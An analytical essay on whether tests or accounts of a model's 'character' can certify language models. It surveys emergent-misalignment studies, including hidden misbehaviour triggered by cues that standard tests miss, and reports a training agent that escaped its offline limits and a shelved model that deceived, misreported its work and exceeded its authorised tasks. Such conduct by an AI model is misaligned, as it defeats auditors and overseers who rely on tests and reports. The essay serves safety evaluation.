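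An account of a model's character could help by connecting its behaviour in tests with its behaviour elsewhere. Most of the evidence for such an account comes from a discovery that Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in 2025 and published as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for programming help followed by an answer containing code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

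The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of the model's answers were harmful, while the original model gave no harmful answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the examples contained secure code, or when the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The second control suggests that the model had learned more than a habit of writing bad code.

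In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set made the model broadly harmful. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not have this effect.

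To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the harmful training. They strengthened each one in the original model to see which produced harmful answers. The feature with the strongest effect was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Weakening it in the harmful models made them behave better.

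*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, builds these findings into a general account. A language model first learns to predict text from sources such as books and websites. To do this well, it has to imitate many sorts of people and fictional characters. Later training then selects and refines one of these characters, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the answer it contains.

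Suppose, for simplicity, that the Assistant has a 99 per cent chance of being careful and a 1 per cent chance of being malicious. A careful assistant writes insecure code in 2 per cent of answers, and a malicious one in 80 per cent. One insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 40, which raises its probability to 29 per cent, and a second independent one raises it to 94 per cent. But if the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would provide it equally often, so the answer is no evidence of malice, which fits the educational control. Marks and colleagues think that treating training strictly as this kind of updating goes somewhat too far, but they find it a useful approximation.

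Their account also explains stranger results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to say that the United States had 38 states. A person who used those names would probably have lived in the nineteenth century. Because the account covers both bird names and insecure code, it is a unification by Friedman's standard.

### What the account predicted in advance

Explaining results after they are known supports a theory less than predicting them. Turner and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that experts surveyed before Betley's results were published found them highly unexpected. General ideas about models imitating characters were already several years old, but they were evidently not enough to foresee the results. Marks and colleagues published their statement of the account a year later.

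The account has since done better. One useful consequence is inoculation prompting, in which developers add to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. In many tests, this prevents the broad misalignment even though the answers in the examples stay the same. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a model that control character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, the same pattern for a trait such as "evil" can respond to an instruction, to examples in the conversation or to further training. This would be surprising if each method changed the model in a different way.

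*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of internal directions linked to characters before any model has become misaligned, then tests their role in the misalignment. This is better evidence that the directions cause misalignment than finding them in a model that is already harmful. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four freely available models. Strengthening single features made up to 62 per cent of a well-behaved model's answers harmful. A search of a million web documents for the likely sources of these features found many stories about villains and domination.

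For certification, the most promising result comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the models still scored zero on the tests of behaviour. Harmful answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the mixture for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Higher activity in the feature was also a sign of a problem that the main test of harmful answers missed in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model scored zero on that test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

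However, the researchers chose this feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and they compared each model with its own earlier version, from before a short period of training. An auditor who receives a finished model may not know what to look for. The single character only roughly described even Wang and colleagues' models. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice, and no model's misbehaviour matched the pattern that any single feature produced.

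### Models that change character with the context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can seem to have one character in tests and another elsewhere. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers replaced "road trip" with "fishing trip" in the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7 per cent of the answers were harmful.

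They also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. To provide a cue, they instructed the model to write its answer as a piece of text inside a Python program, which resembled the coding examples but was otherwise innocent:

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Harmful answers without the cue | Harmful answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
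| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

An auditor who used only the standard questions would have approved the GPT-4o models. Later training on good examples did not reliably solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues eliminated nearly all of a misaligned model's harmful answers by training it on just 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations after the insecure code, and the models could still misbehave when a prompt contained coding cues. Secure code may work better because it resembles the harmful examples more closely, but the standard tests cannot show whether it does, because the models would pass them either way.

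The educational control was also less clear-cut than it had seemed, because a GPT-4.1 model trained on those examples gave harmful answers when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. After inoculation prompting, an instruction similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger harmful answers even if it meant the opposite. This is hard to explain if the model learns from what each example implies about the Assistant's intentions, since an instruction with the opposite meaning should imply the opposite intentions.

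Supporters of the persona account can say that these models have learned conditional characters, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest. That is a fair description, but it weakens the account as a basis for certification. If a model may have a different character for each kind of prompt, a tester has to check each kind, so certification still requires many separate tests.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that training data explain the misbehaviour better than a general evil character does. For each of 822 prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on that prompt and its average activity on the harmful training examples. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to those examples. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was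 −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose.

Their comparison of different harmful models also counts against a single shared character. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed in nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, but found that the direction for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. One model trained on bad medical advice gave harmful answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing that model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30 per cent. Removing the insecure-code direction instead, as a safety measure that assumed a shared character might, more than tripled the rate to 15.28 per cent.

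Li and colleagues' rule has limits. The correlation of −0.73 is for averages of groups of up to 20 prompts, in the layer of each model where the rule worked best. Distance also did not predict the effect of only rewording a prompt or adding random words to it, although these changes had large effects on the answers. To show that the harmful models had not simply adopted an evil character, Li and colleagues compared them with models told to act evil. On average, distance did not predict how much harm the models told to act evil did, but in one of the four it predicted harm as well as it did in the fine-tuned version. The results are therefore better evidence that training data affect a model's behaviour than that its character has no effect.

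Other experiments also gave mixed results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment spreads widely, but its strength depends more on the task, such as tutoring, than on the subject. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, placed harmful examples in the prompt instead of training on them. Presenting them as answers for the assistant to continue raised the rate of harmful answers by 30 to 32 percentage points in one Gemini model, as one would expect from the persona account, but made no difference in several others.

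Training on good answers can also make a model behave worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on answers that were appropriate in one context and tested them in contexts where the same behaviour was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent. If each good answer were simply evidence of a good character, this training should have done no harm.

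It is also unclear how harmful training changes a model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the Assistant takes on a worse character or the model becomes less able to keep characters apart. It proposes an experiment that would train a model on harmful examples while preserving its ability to imitate different people. The answer matters to an auditor because a model with a stable bad character should be easier to detect than one whose character varies unpredictably.

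Marks and colleagues do not claim their account is complete. They consider the possibility that a model has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant, in which case an auditor could understand the Assistant perfectly and still miss the danger. They also attribute some strange behaviour to limited ability. For example, a model that calls "3 + 5 = 8" incorrect and then accepts it may be portraying a consistent character badly. This is plausible, but an account that explains human-like behaviour by the character and everything else by faulty portrayal is hard to refute unless its proponents specify beforehand which failures they would attribute to each.

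### How companies decided in 2026

Companies can combine both kinds of evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models also use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

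In a safety case, a company has to explain why its test results should hold in real use. It might claim that a model will rarely deceive its users because it did so in none of 10,000 trials. It might then add that the trials resemble normal use and that the model did not recognise them as tests. A reviewer can ask for evidence for each claim. An account of the model's character could support claims about untested situations, but the reviewer should then ask whether anyone has tried prompts that resemble unusual parts of the training data.

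The law also affects which models companies assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's AI Act. These include models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get round human oversight.

Assessing a model just before release may be too late if it can do damage during training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at all stages of training, partly because its agents had been involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones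 to gather "more evidence of alignment". In September it also proposed safety cases for training. The smaller runs are useful evidence only if the large model will behave like the small ones, just as tests on fuel bundles are useful only if a full reactor core will behave like the bundles.

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards. Monitoring can detect unpredicted failures, but only after they have begun.

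Later that month, OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint also reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions.

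As reported, the decision depended on separate tests and did not require a theory of the model's character. The decision was also to reject the model, and tests are well suited to that, because the failures would be worrying even if the model had recognised some of the tests. Neither Rai nor Mint gives the failure rates or the threshold, so their readers cannot judge how far short the model fell or whether a slightly better one would have been safe. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. This objection raises Rudner's question of how much evidence is enough, and the people an error would harm are mostly outside the company.

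### London's case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known argument for relying on tests without an explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he considered systems that diagnose disease accurately although nobody can explain how. He disagreed with the many people who think doctors should prefer a less accurate system that they can understand, arguing that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They were justified in using these treatments because they had evidence that the treatments helped.

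London also warned that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that makes sense in theory may fail in practice. For example, patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did so, but when researchers tested two of them in a large trial, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. Someone could make a similar mistake by suppressing a model's toxic persona feature and assuming that the model is safe.

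Some critics deny that doctors have to choose between a model they can understand and an accurate one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Where this is true, the readable model is clearly better. But nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does, so her argument does not help the company that has to certify one.

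Another objection is that measured accuracy can hide a dangerous error. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate method, but a readable set of rules trained on the same records linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Hospitals had often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that treatment had lowered their risk. If doctors had used the prediction to send these patients home, some might have died. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same pattern, along with others they could not see, so they chose a less accurate model that they could understand.

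London can answer that nobody had validated the network for deciding whom to treat. He recommends using a system only for tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and predicting who survives under existing care is a different task from deciding whom to treat. This is a good answer, but it relies on someone noticing the difference. In the pneumonia project, people noticed it because they could read the rules. An explanation can therefore help people decide what to test, even if it does not replace the test.

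Bjerring and Busch argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021) that patients are entitled to reasons for a recommendation, so that they can weigh it against their own values, and that a doctor who relies on an opaque system cannot provide those reasons. This argument about a patient's right to take part in the decision is a good reason to value explanations, but it doesn't show that the system with the better explanation makes fewer mistakes.

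London's argument is strongest for a system with one task and a result that people can check. A general language model is not limited to one task, and it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, whereas aspirin acts on the body in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. London's reasons for distrusting untested theories still apply to accounts of a model's character, but his reasons for trusting test results are weaker for language models than for medicine.

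### Whether a network has any unity to discover

Physicists dismiss a law of gravity that makes an exception for gold spheres because, according to Nicholas Maxwell, they assume that nature is unified. It would be a mistake to assume the same of a trained network. As with the learned weather models, training does not require a network to follow one rule for every input, and Dubiński and colleagues made one whose behaviour changes when someone mentions fishing.

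Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect some unity. A model learns to imitate characters before developers train it as an assistant, and adapting one of these characters is probably easier than learning unrelated habits from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which reshaped the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. This claim is about one process and researchers can test it, unlike Maxwell's assumption about the universe. But Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it may become less accurate as developers do more of this later training.

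If a model has one character, a few tests can show a great deal. Suppose that 5 per cent of candidate models have a bad character, which makes them give harmful answers to 20 per cent of open questions. Such a model has only a 0.8⁵⁰ chance, or about 1 in 70,000, of getting through 50 questions without a harmful answer. Fifty clean answers therefore reduce the probability of a bad character from 5 per cent to less than one in a million. But if a model with a bad character gives harmful answers only in response to a cue found in one question in 10,000, the same 50 answers leave the probability at almost exactly 5 per cent.

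This is Myrvold's argument for unification applied to certification. The arithmetic works as well for networks as for planets, but the auditor has to know how probable it is that the model has a single character. If she assumed that it does, she would be taking for granted the reassurance she needs to check.

Unlike physicists, who have only one universe to study, AI researchers can train hundreds of networks and count how often good behaviour in standard tests goes with good behaviour elsewhere. They can also plant faults in some of the networks and ask auditors to work out which ones. The results would show how far to trust an account of a model's character, at least for models made in a similar way. Existing experiments mostly use short periods of artificial training, so the rates they found may not apply to a model that a company has trained for months.

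Developers can also try to make a model's character more unified, whereas physicists cannot make nature more unified. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. They describe Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its Claude models should behave, partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for them. If this works, test results should better predict how a model will behave in untested situations. To check this, auditors would still have to look for situations where the character changes, starting with prompts that resemble the worst or strangest examples in the training data. Until they have done so, a sign of bad character inside a model is a good reason to delay its release, though finding no such sign is a poor reason to approve it.
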